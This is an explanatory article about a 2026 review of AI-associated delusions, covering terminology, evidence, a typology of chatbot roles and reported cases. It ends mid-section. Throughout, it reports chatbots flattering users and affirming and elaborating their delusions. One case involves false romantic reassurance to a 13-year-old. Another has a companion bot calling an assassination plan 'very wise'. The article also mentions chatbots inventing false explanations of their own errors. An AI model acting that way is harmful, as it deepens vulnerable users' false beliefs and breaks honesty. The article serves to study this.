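# The 2026 Lancet Psychiatry review of AI-associated delusions by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues

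## What the review is and what it argues

AI-associated delusions are delusions that arise or grow alongside sustained use of an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues use the term without making any claim about cause. Newspapers more often write of "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Morrin is a psychiatrist at the South London and Maudsley hospital trust and a doctoral fellow at King's College London. The group's main work on the subject is Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, which *The Lancet Psychiatry* published online on 5 March 2026 and later in volume 13, pages 522–530. Morrin and colleagues argue that a chatbot that agrees too readily can reinforce delusions, especially in people already prone to psychosis.

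Morrin's eleven co-authors are Ben Alderson-Day, Sagnik Bhattacharya, Francesca DelGuidice, Udita Iyengar, Michael Levin, James MacCabe, Luke Nicholls, Thomas Pollak, Stefania Tognin, Ricardo Twumasi and Jenny Yiend. Besides King's and the hospital trust, their affiliations include the City University of New York, Tufts University, Durham University and a Lived Experience Advisory Board at King's, whose members have first-hand experience of mental illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of 185 reports of harm, discloses that Morrin and Pollak receive mental health research funding from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for work unrelated to that analysis.

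The review is a Personal View, a format for arguing a position. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), which shares two authors with the review, lists it as a peer-reviewed "Personal View with synthesis of 20 cases". Some news reports, including Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots may reinforce delusional thinking*, misleadingly called it a study. The twenty cases came from the media, and the synthesis was narrative. Morrin and colleagues read the accounts, grouped recurring features and interpreted them in the light of existing theory. Such work can establish that a pattern recurs in reports and can propose an explanation for it. It has no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who stayed well, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate or isolate a cause.

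### From news reports to a journal article

In 2023, before the cases emerged, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Augustin and colleagues, he gave two reasons: the exchanges feel realistic, and the technology is opaque enough to allow paranoid explanations of it.

The press accounts that Morrin's group first collected date from April to June 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, excessively sycophantic. That same month, the company let ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another. Morrin and colleagues point to both changes in their analysis of the 185 reports, where the onset of harm clusters in mid-2025, but they add that the cluster may simply reflect growing use.

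The group posted the first version of the review, *Delusions by design?*, as a preprint on PsyArXiv, before peer review. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later test of chatbots, dates it to July 2025. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) reports that it drew on 17 cases from news articles. The preprint's abstract describes it as a "perspective piece", so the group presented it as an argument, as it later did with the journal version.

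In the journal article, the number of cases rose to twenty, and the title no longer suggested that the harm might be there "by design". A conference abstract under the old title, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026, after the journal article, but mentions only about 15 cases. The authors probably wrote it early and conference publishing was slow. The abstract is still useful as a short summary of their method and conclusions. They combined case reports, media accounts and early research with theories of psychosis and literature on AI safety.

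### Delusion, psychosis and mania

In an August 2025 interview with Pharmaceutical Technology, Morrin described delusions as "fixed, firm, false beliefs". The two main diagnostic manuals are more careful. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the American DSM-5-TR defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, and that the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the person's culture does not treat the belief as normal. This cultural condition keeps the definition from including every religious conviction that an outsider finds strange. It also matters for chatbots, because a person whose chatbot agrees with a belief may feel that someone else shares it. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) observes that such agreement often reflects the user's own views and does not represent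 a social consensus.

The definition is hard to apply. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, a philosophical critique of the popular label, point out that certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content are the traditional marks of a delusion, but that none of these is necessary. They also note that these marks are poor at separating delusions from superstition, conspiracy thinking and religious experience. In the analysis of 185 reports, pairs of clinically experienced raters read each report and agreed on how to code the presence of delusions in 70.8 per cent of cases. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate and suggest that brief accounts often leave out how firmly the person held the belief. Newspaper stories can also omit this.

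Psychosis is a broader term than delusion. It means a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. A hallucination is a perception-like experience with no external source, such as hearing a voice when no one is speaking. Disorganised thinking shows in speech that slides from one topic to another or stops making sense. A person can have a delusion without either of these, which seems to be the case in most of the reported chatbot cases. Morrin told Scientific American, for its article *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the 17 early cases showed clear signs of delusional beliefs but none of the other symptoms expected in a chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia.

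Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood, high energy and little sleep, sometimes with delusions. It can resemble psychosis and overlap with it. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues describe chatbot users absorbed in a project that they have built up with the chatbot and that seems enormously important to them. Their mood is expansive, and they neglect food, sleep and other people. Some of them hold no clearly delusional belief. A journalist could easily report such a person as a case of "AI psychosis".

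### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. To write a reply, it calculates which word or word fragment is likely to follow the conversation so far, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) describe this process as statistical pattern-matching over language, without awareness or intention.

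A small experiment cited by Augustin and colleagues shows how a language model relies on statistical associations between words. Researchers gave GPT-4o the beginning "He likes yellow. He works as a…", and the model completed it with "school bus driver". Liking yellow is no evidence that someone drives a school bus, but the words often appear together in American English. Brosnahan and Lipińska describe a user who asked a chatbot to calculate a hash, a string of characters that a fixed formula derives from a number, and got a wrong one. When the user asked why, the chatbot's first explanation was that it had mixed up the result with another hash in its cache, and its second was that it had been lazy and overconfident. Brosnahan and Lipińska regard both explanations as plausible but false, because the chatbot had no inner process of the kind it described. A user who asks a chatbot whether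 it is conscious, or whether it really believes what it has written, gets an answer generated in the same way.

The chatbot has no memory beyond what the software stores and feeds back in, so each new reply builds on the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies, including any that went along with an odd idea. Morrin and colleagues note in *Playing with the dials of belief* that this context shapes both the style and the logic of later replies, which move closer to the user's way of seeing things as the conversation goes on.

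Developers train models further with human ratings because prediction alone does not make a helpful assistant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Au Yeung and colleagues summarise research from 2023 which found that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. For example, if one reply corrects a mistaken statement and another warmly agrees with it, raters who share the mistake may score the second higher. The adjustment then makes the model more likely to agree, and this effect accumulates over many ratings.

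The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy. In the preprint's abstract, the authors partly blame designs that "maximise engagement and affirmation", which is a claim about commercial purpose as well as training. But the mechanism just described would produce sycophancy without anyone intending it, even at a company that wanted only satisfied raters.

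Tests outside psychiatry have measured models' tendency to agree with users. In SycEval, which used questions in mathematics and medicine, models gave up a correct answer to fit a user's wrong belief at a rate of 14.66 per cent. In SYCON-Bench, which put models under pressure over several rounds, they typically gave way within a handful of turns, and further training meant to align them with human wishes made the problem worse. Au Yeung and colleagues report both results as signs of a general property of current models. Neither test measured what happens to the user's belief.

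Augustin and colleagues complain that writers on delusions use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, including endorsing a belief, elaborating it, gushing over it and mirroring the user's emotions. The difference between endorsing and elaborating is important because elaborating gives the belief new content. A reply that merely tells a man he is right to suspect his neighbours supports his suspicion without changing it, but one that also suggests what they might be planning adds to it.

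### The argument in steps

The authors' case rests on four claims. The numbering and wording below are reconstructed from their abstracts and interviews and from other scholars' accounts of the review.

1. Some people develop delusions, or find existing ones deepening, during long periods of chatbot use.
2. In those conversations the chatbot's replies affirmed the delusional ideas and elaborated them.
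3. The replies strengthened the beliefs, and did not merely record an illness that was advancing anyway.
4. People already vulnerable to psychosis are most at risk.

Therefore chatbots need clinical testing, and they need safeguards that developers and clinicians design together with patients.

The most modest of the four claims is that delusions arise or deepen during chatbot use, since it requires only that the two happen together. Media reports can support it if some of them are broadly accurate. Morrin and colleagues found recurring delusional themes, such as a spiritual mission or a sentient AI, and a recurring course of events. In the conference abstract, they describe conversations that began with practical tasks and escalated into fixation.

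A transcript can show whether the replies affirmed and elaborated the ideas, at least in the conversation it records. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), which draws on the review among other sources, describes cases in which chatbots validated false beliefs and built on them, and a few striking ones in which the chatbot suggested the belief. Sapatkin also reports from the preprint that when a user writes something muddled, a model by default interprets it charitably and continues instead of asking what the user means. This may lend coherence to incoherent thinking.

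Most of the dispute is about whether the replies strengthened the beliefs. Sapatkin quotes the preprint's description of a "slippery slope", in which validation amplifies whatever theme already matters to the user, the user engages more, and the extra engagement brings more validation. The published review calls the outcome epistemic drift, which Nielsen and Osler quote it as defining as a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". This explanation is coherent and fits what developers and researchers have found about sycophancy. But the sequence of events would look the same if the illness came first. A person on the way into psychosis may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot through the night because the world has begun to seem frightening. Morrin and colleagues raise this possibility themselves in *Playing with the dials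 of belief*, and suggest that heavy use might even be an attempt to find reassurance. Augustin and colleagues say outright that no reported case has established a causal relationship.

Morrin and colleagues base their claim that vulnerable people are at special risk more on psychiatric theory than on the reported cases. People with psychosis tend to detect intentions where there are none, and a program that writes in the first person and seems to care gives them many occasions to do so. The media accounts cannot confirm the claim because, as the authors concede according to Sapatkin, nobody can yet determine which of the reported people had risk factors beforehand. Nielsen and Osler also cite the review for the suggestion that vulnerable people may seek out more intense conversations in the first place. If so, a high number of vulnerable people among those affected would partly reflect who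 uses chatbots in this way.

Much of the conclusion, though not all of it, would survive if the causal claim failed. Morrin and colleagues propose, for example, that a patient could write instructions while well about how an AI system should respond to signs of relapse. Such a plan could help even if the chatbot had done nothing to bring the relapse on, because the signs would still appear in the conversation. The demand that developers make their models less agreeable depends more on the causal claim, at least as a measure against delusions, because it assumes that agreement does harm. Doubt about the causal claim strengthens the call for testing, since trials would be pointless if everyone already knew the effects. In the abstract of *Delusions by design?*, Morrin and colleagues write that their own proposals also "must be urgently trialled and co-designed with service users and clinicians".

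Morrin and colleagues want patients' chatbot use to be supervised, partly because they expect people with psychotic disorders to use chatbots whatever psychiatrists advise. They do not tell patients to avoid chatbots, and their conference abstract describes language models as possible "coping aids" as well as a destabilising influence. Sapatkin reports one speculative use from the preprint. Some people with schizophrenia hear a few distinct, threatening voices, and a predictable, friendly chatbot might draw their attention away from the voices. Someone who now rehearses arguments with a persecutor could then spend some of that time talking to the chatbot instead.

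### What the authors left open

Morrin and colleagues do not know how common AI-associated delusions are, and their conference abstract lists prevalence and long-term course among the unknowns. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 of 800 million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company has validated this figure, and that it cannot be used to separate AI-associated delusions from psychosis in general. Someone whose illness began years before ChatGPT existed would be counted.

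The largest open question is whether a chatbot can cause de novo psychosis, which is psychosis in someone with no earlier illness or known vulnerability. Morrin and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that it is unclear whether such cases have occurred or can occur. In the conference abstract they put it slightly differently, saying that current evidence points to reinforcement of delusional beliefs rather than "induction of de novo schizophrenia". The second statement covers only schizophrenia, which is one lasting disorder among several forms of psychosis. A person could have a first, brief delusional episode without it.

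Morrin told Pharmaceutical Technology that if chatbots were causing psychosis out of nowhere on a large scale, hospitals everywhere would be seeing massive increases in new patients, and in August 2025 they were not. This is a sound argument against a common effect but a weak one against a rare effect, because a few extra cases spread over many countries would go unnoticed among the first episodes of psychosis that services see every year, particularly if nobody asked those patients about chatbots.

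Individual histories do not easily settle the question either. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* notes that some of the people in the reported cases had no recorded severe mental illness. They may still have had a family history nobody mentioned or early signs nobody noticed. Nielsen and Osler suspect the question may well stay open for this kind of reason. In August 2026, five months after the review appeared, Au Yeung and colleagues, with Morrin as joint first author, still listed it among the questions that could be answered only as clinical reports accumulate.

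## "AI-associated delusions" or "AI psychosis"

Nobody knows whether a chatbot can cause psychosis, so the name for these cases needs some care because it could suggest an answer. The review's "AI-associated delusions" and the newspapers' "AI psychosis" differ in what they imply about a person's symptoms and their cause.

### What each term claims

The review uses "AI-associated delusions" for delusions that arose or grew during sustained chatbot use, even if the illness might have developed anyway. Augustin and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as persistent false beliefs "actively co-constructed and elaborated through sustained AI interaction". Their definition makes a stronger claim about cause, so a psychiatrist applying it has to show that the chatbot supplied part of the belief, which usually means reading the conversation. A woman whose delusion grew while her chatbot kept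 disagreeing with it would meet only the review's definition. Neither definition covers a man who has never used a chatbot but believes that one controls him.

"AI psychosis" has no agreed definition. Au Yeung and colleagues describe it as a popular label for psychotic symptoms, most often delusions, that begin or worsen in the context of intensive chatbot use. Under this description, a person who heard voices but had no delusions could have it. Like the review's description, theirs leaves open whether chatbot use causes the symptoms. But many readers will take "AI psychosis" to mean psychosis that AI produced, and Au Yeung and colleagues give this implication as a reason to avoid the term.

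In 2025 Au Yeung and co-authors had used a much wider definition, which covered any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use. Nielsen and Osler object that this would include a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after long chats. Such a person often knows that the worry is part of an illness and has not lost touch with reality.

A third term, "AI-induced psychosis", names AI as the cause. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer it for its "etiological precision" (precision about cause), but say they use "induced" only to describe the cases and do not claim causation. It is hard to see what the word describes if not a cause, and readers who see the term only in a title will miss the disclaimer.

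The case for the review's term, "AI-associated delusions", is that the reports mostly describe delusions and nobody has proved causation. The argument about causation is strong, but the one about symptoms depends on who reported the cases. Morrin found no other clear psychotic symptoms in the early press cases, and Tong and colleagues, who worked from the review's appendix of cases, also call hallucinations uncommon. But a journalist is more likely to record a striking belief than a slight disorder of speech. Clinicians have seen more varied symptoms. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chatbot psychosis*, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 people in 2025 whose symptoms were tied to long chatbot use and included hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions.

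Hospital records also suggest that a term covering only delusions describes just part of the chatbot-related psychosis that a large hospital treats. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 patients whose chatbot use, in their judgement, had made psychosis worse. Seven had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and seven of bipolar disorder with psychotic features. None had delusional disorder, the diagnosis for people with lasting delusions and few other symptoms. The study included only patients with a psychotic diagnosis, so the sample leans towards serious illness, and a diagnosis doesn't show which symptoms a patient had while using the chatbot.

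### Reported cases and the diagnostic manuals

In August 2026, Au Yeung, Morrin and three colleagues compared the reported cases with the symptoms of psychosis in the DSM-5-TR and ICD-11. The cases mainly involve delusions, in which people believe that the chatbot is sentient, has special knowledge or loves them. Hallucinations are rare, and some experiences that resemble them are closer to interpretation, as when a person reads a "voice" or an intention into text on a screen. A few accounts mention full hallucinations, but these occurred during periods of escalating chatbot use and lack of sleep, and severe sleep loss can cause hallucinations on its own.

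The reports also contain little of the broken, loosely connected speech found in schizophrenia. Instead, people write at great length with the chatbot and adopt its leaps of association, so that the two keep returning to a shared story. Their behaviour is purposeful but centred on the chatbot. They give up sleep, work and relationships for it, and some act on what they take to be its instructions.

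Au Yeung and colleagues find no clear sign of "negative symptoms", the psychiatric term for losses, such as a loss of motivation, emotional expression or interest in company. The people in the reports withdraw from friends but are intensely sociable with the chatbot, so they seem to have redirected their sociability rather than lost it. The reports also don't describe passivity, the experience that an outside force is inserting thoughts or controlling the body. Some users let the chatbot make their decisions, but they do so willingly.

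This makes the reported cases look narrower than schizophrenia. But the comparison is only a narrative summary, and Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns, including the redirected sociability and the willing deference, come from their own clinical framing and not directly from the cases. Tong and colleagues looked at much the same stories and saw a resemblance to schizophrenia, because the delusions were bizarre, behaviour changed dramatically and some people may have lost motivation. If a man stops seeing his friends to talk to a chatbot, a clinician would need to find out whether he still wants company to tell which reading fits.

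The August paper, on which Morrin is joint first author, uses "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon, on the ground that this describes an association without asserting a cause, and keeps "AI psychosis" for the popular label. So within six months Morrin had put his name to both "AI-associated delusions" and "AI-associated psychosis". "Psychosis" is the broader noun, which makes sense in a paper that compares every kind of psychotic symptom, but the change suggests that Morrin is more committed to the word "associated" than to "delusions".

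### Whether to recognise a new disorder

Au Yeung and colleagues also ask whether psychiatry should recognise a distinct disorder. A name could help clinicians notice a pattern they would otherwise miss. They compare it to gaming disorder, whose addition to the ICD-11 in 2018 they think made people more aware of problematic gaming. Agreed criteria would let researchers in different hospitals count the same thing, and regulators could log cases as they log the side effects of medicines. Clinicians could develop specific treatments, such as exercises in which patients check a chatbot's statements against reality. Health services and insurers might also take patients more seriously.

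Au Yeung and colleagues rate pressure on developers as the greatest benefit. They note that public discussion has already led companies to add safeguards and pay for research, and that in December 2025 the association of US state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangers the public. This happened without an official diagnosis, so it is unclear how much a diagnosis would add. Nielsen and Osler reject the term "AI psychosis" on scientific grounds. They accept that it has political force but doubt that this will last. After public complaints about flattery, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

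However, psychiatrists may already have the diagnoses they need. When they assess someone with psychosis, they write an account of why the person fell ill at that time, and this can include chatbot use as a factor, just as it can include bereavement or drug use. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that the ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder might cover some cases. Nielsen and Osler suspect that it covers many of those in the review, since the people seem to have had mainly delusions, which began abruptly and cleared within weeks or even days. The diagnosis fits imperfectly because Au Yeung and colleagues describe the typical course as a gradual spiral out of everyday use. The delusion itself could still have begun suddenly after months of ordinary chatting, but news stories seldom date symptoms precisely enough to tell.

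Nielsen and Osler add an argument from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who separated the form of an experience from its content. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in delusional disorder, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. By the same reasoning, patients who share a preoccupation with AI do not necessarily have the same illness. Machines have also long appeared in delusions. In 1810 a physician published the case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, likewise see a familiar illness in a contemporary form. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, place the cases on a continuum with established psychotic disorders.

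Au Yeung and colleagues reply that people have long had delusions about technology, but that it is arguably new for the technology to help build the delusion. The air loom could not answer Matthews or add to his theory. This difference affects how a belief can develop, but it does not yet amount to a new disorder, because a new route into psychosis may lead to an illness that psychiatrists already know.

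The label "AI psychosis" can also do harm. Au Yeung and colleagues consider it stigmatising and connect it with the habit of describing software faults with words for severe mental illness, as when people say that a chatbot "hallucinates". Nielsen and Osler worry that people who have fallen in love with a chatbot but are otherwise well may fear seeming psychotic and hide the attachment from relatives and doctors, who would be the first to notice if something went wrong. The label may also draw attention away from other harms, such as when a chatbot endlessly reassures someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder or agrees with someone with an eating disorder about their weight.

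Au Yeung and colleagues raise a subtler worry about looping effects. A classification can change how people understand themselves and behave, which changes the group it describes. Someone frightened by a week of sleepless chatting might read about AI psychosis, or hear of it from the chatbot, and start to interpret their experiences that way. Later cases would then resemble the published ones partly because people knew about them, and researchers could mistake the resemblance for proof of a distinct syndrome.

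Morrin and colleagues do not decide whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis. They call for a standard working definition that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with lived experience would formally agree on, and they want clinicians to ask about chatbot use whether or not the diagnosis is adopted. Most of the benefits they list would follow from these two steps. Researchers need a definition to count cases, but they can write one without declaring a new disorder. This is the better course while most of the evidence is anecdotal, because a working definition is much easier to revise than an entry in a diagnostic manual.

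### Four roles for a chatbot

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, would ask what the chatbot did instead of using a single label. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he recalls that news stories led him to expect a wave of patients, which never came. He published a typology of four possible roles for a chatbot in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, who contributed a patient's perspective.

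A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. It is an amplifier if it worsens symptoms in someone who has such a history. Torous imagines a patient who is managing an illness well until they start spending whole nights on a make-believe romance with a chatbot, sleeping less and seeing fewer people. A coauthor helps the user develop a harmful story over many exchanges and may encourage them to act on it. Torous's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, the British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Nielsen and Osler recount that his Replika companion had described the plan as "very wise". The chatbot is the object if the delusion is about it, for instance if a person developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers. Torous expects that such a person would probably develop schizophrenia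 even if they lost access to the chatbot.

Torous calls the catalyst role the "truest form of AI psychosis" and believes it is very rare. On this view, AI was not the catalyst in most of the cases that newspapers call AI psychosis.

The roles can overlap because "catalyst" and "amplifier" describe how a chatbot affected the course of an illness, while "coauthor" and "object" describe its part in the delusion. A chatbot that worsened a man's illness by helping him write a scripture about its divinity would be an amplifier, coauthor and object. Bergson and colleagues nevertheless gave each patient at most one role. Their raters agreed in 83.3 per cent of cases. They put nobody in the coauthor group, perhaps because hospital notes rarely include patients' conversations with chatbots.

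Augustin and colleagues give another reason to distinguish catalysts from amplifiers. In someone with an existing psychotic illness, a chatbot may act on known habits of thought, such as reaching conclusions on little evidence. They think previously healthy people are better compared to those who drift into conspiracy beliefs or cults. If they are right, any single term, including the review's own, groups together people who became deluded in different ways and may need different help.

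### Existential drift

The dispute so far has been about symptoms, mostly beliefs. Nielsen and Osler argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that a person's broader experience of reality can change, with or without a delusion. They work in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people experience the world. They point out that other people ordinarily help maintain a shared sense of reality, as when a friend finds a theory far-fetched or a colleague remembers a meeting differently. A chatbot has no view of its own from which to challenge a user, but its replies are enough like a person's that the user can feel accompanied and understood.

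A user's sense of what is real and ordinary may shift over time. Nielsen and Osler call this existential drift and distinguish it from the review's epistemic drift, which concerns beliefs and trust in shared knowledge. Suppose a woman spends months discussing car number plates with a chatbot. In epistemic drift, she comes to believe that the plates carry messages. In existential drift, the street begins to feel full of significance and her family's indifference begins to seem odd, even if she can't name any new belief.

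Nielsen and Osler suggest that a person in this situation might feel torn between the world she shares with the chatbot and the world of everyone else. Or she might notice nothing, because the chatbot's companionship hides the isolation that would otherwise have warned her. Such drift is not necessarily an illness. It resembles what happens in a cult or a conspiracy group, but it involves only one person and a program. Nielsen and Osler would call it psychosis when the person can no longer see how strange her view looks to others.

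The objection applies most strongly to the word "delusions", because a clinician who checks only for fixed false beliefs could miss a person whose whole outlook has begun to shift. But Nielsen and Osler call their account of how the drift happens speculative, and they do not test it on interviews with users or propose a way to measure the drift. The idea could also become as broad as the label they criticise, because existential drift can occur in healthy people.

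### The 13-year-old girl

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose case none of the terms fits well. Her parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, bizarre behaviour and confusion that came and went. She had a mild fever, a fast heartbeat, pressured speech and grandiose delusions. She believed that her thoughts were being broadcast, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

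Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it, "like a replacement friend".

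Fever with fluctuating confusion can be a sign of infection or inflammation of the brain, in which case the chatbot would have been incidental. Doctors admitted her to a children's ward for extensive physical investigations and found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina still thinks that she probably had a viral illness at the time, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, and a family history of affective (mood) disorder. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment at home with the antipsychotic olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. She had a depressive episode about two months after she first came to hospital, and her diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and depression.

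"AI-associated delusions" fits the belief in supernatural powers, which the chatbot's replies had encouraged, but it leaves out the voices, the insomnia and the mania. "AI psychosis" covers more of the symptoms but names only one of at least half a dozen possible causes. The diagnosis of bipolar disorder is the most useful to a doctor for choosing treatment and judging the risk of another episode, but it doesn't mention the chatbot. Aquilina uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" and concludes that chatbots can help bring on or prolong serious mental illness in combination with other risks. Her wording fits the evidence better than either of the first two terms.

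The girl's case also shows a weakness in the four-role typology. She had never been psychotic before, so the chatbot would count as a catalyst by the simple definition. But Torous also describes a catalyst as acting on someone who was unlikely to develop the illness, and her family history makes it doubtful that she was. The chatbot's agreeableness may also have mattered less than her lost sleep, which can trigger mania. She would have lost just as much sleep spending five hours a night with a chatbot that contradicted her. Or mania may already have been keeping her awake, and the chatbot filled the time.

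### Usage in late 2026

The review's term did not become standard. In October 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* published the Vanderbilt study with "Artificial Intelligence Psychosis" in its title. Bergson and colleagues define the term as chatbot use that worsens psychosis. This definition is causal, although they concede that their design cannot establish causation. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* offers "AI-mediated psychosis" as a provisional research construct, and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* uses "AI-mediated delusions". In August, Østergaard (2026) used none of these terms in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, and instead named the patient's diagnosis and symptoms and added that they developed during intense use of ChatGPT. This is the most informative approach for a single patient, but it gives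 researchers no common name to search for.

Publications for clinicians mostly kept the popular label. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), a report on the Vanderbilt study, switches to "AI-induced psychosis" in its opening sentence, as if the two terms meant the same thing. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), a magazine article from September, puts the label in quotation marks.

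The science press article *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026), from late October, puts the term in quotation marks. The technology site Futurism was less careful in June. It covered a new paper on "AI-associated delusions" by Augustin and colleagues under the headline *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026), although the paper leaves the question of cause open.

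The definition also affects the number of cases. Bergson and colleagues kept their 28 patients separate from another 28 who had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. Applying the label to both groups would have doubled the number of cases. Applying it whenever AI came up, as Torous complains that people now do, would have added 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use was neutral, such as searching for recipes.

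## The twenty media-reported cases as evidence

The review's twenty cases come from news stories, so its account of what these delusions contain and how they develop depends heavily on what journalists chose to report.

### How the authors gathered the cases

Sapatkin reports that, for the preprint, the authors used news articles from April to June 2025 that described a case in detail. Tong and colleagues mention Rolling Stone and the technology site Futurism among the sources of the cases in the preprint's appendix. In the conference abstract, Morrin and colleagues also cite the reporter Kashmir Hill, who wrote *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) for The New York Times.

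The review's abstract gives no search terms and no rule for deciding what counted as a case. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) give both in a later review of news coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News, screened the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 articles about 36 cases, so a reader who doubts their selection can at least repeat the search.

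There were about 15 cases in the conference abstract, 17 in the preprint and 20 in the journal article. The first count may be approximate because some news articles contain several stories, a few only a line or two long, and Morrin and colleagues may have had to decide which were detailed enough to include. The main themes were the same in all three versions. Percentages mean little with so few cases, since reclassifying one case changes the result by five points or more.

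### Three themes and other ways to sort them

People in the spiritual or messianic group believe they are awakening, have a mission or have uncovered a hidden truth about reality. According to Tong and colleagues, one person in the appendix felt called to save the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" written with a chatbot. Others believe the chatbot is conscious or divine, and often that they have a special role in its story. One held the title of "spark bearer" for bringing a chatbot character called Lumina to life. The remaining theme is romantic or emotional attachment, in which the user interprets a chatbot's affectionate replies as love from a real being.

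A person can believe that AI is conscious without being deluded. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20 per cent of American adults thought that AI systems were already conscious, so the belief is fairly common in the culture. It looks more like a delusion when the person also claims to have been chosen to wake the machine, or gives up a job to protect it.

In *We Build Around It*, the Substack writer valethrum, who belongs to a community of people with AI companions, objects to the romantic theme. Valethrum complains that the review calls a chatbot's affection mimicry from the start, so any attachment must be projection. This is a fair warning against treating attachment as a symptom. But the theme concerns the belief that the chatbot loves the user back, and a person can be wrong about that even if their own feelings are real.

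Morrin, speaking to the Guardian, sorted the delusions into grandiose, romantic and paranoid types, which are older psychiatric categories that apply equally well to delusions unrelated to AI. The romantic type corresponds to the review's attachment theme. People with grandiose delusions greatly overrate their own importance or powers. This describes the messianic cases and many of those about sentient AI, because people who believe they were chosen to awaken a god also believe they are important. Paranoid delusions do not match any of the review's three themes.

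The appendix contained some paranoid cases. Tong and colleagues re-sorted the same material into four themes, one of which was persecution and conspiracy. In these accounts, chatbots told users that the FBI was targeting them or gave them information about human trafficking conspiracies. The review's three themes are therefore better understood as the most distinctive than as a complete list.

Grandiosity seems to be the most common feature, present in 15 of the 20 cases according to valethrum. Morrin and colleagues later analysed 185 reports that people had submitted through a support group's website, and found a similar but weaker pattern. Among the 102 reports with clear delusions, 57 per cent involved grandiose beliefs, 46 per cent belief in AI consciousness, and 34 per cent persecutory beliefs. One report could include several of these.

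Newspapers are more likely to hear about grandiose cases because the people involved sometimes contact reporters themselves. In 2025, technology reporters at The New York Times received messages from people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed a world-changing truth to them and had told them to make it public. Someone who believes that an intelligence agency is watching them has much less reason to write to a newspaper.

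### Eugene Torres and the 19-storey building

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, was one of the people who wrote in. The review includes his case, which Augustin and colleagues cite for his exchange with ChatGPT about a 19-storey building.

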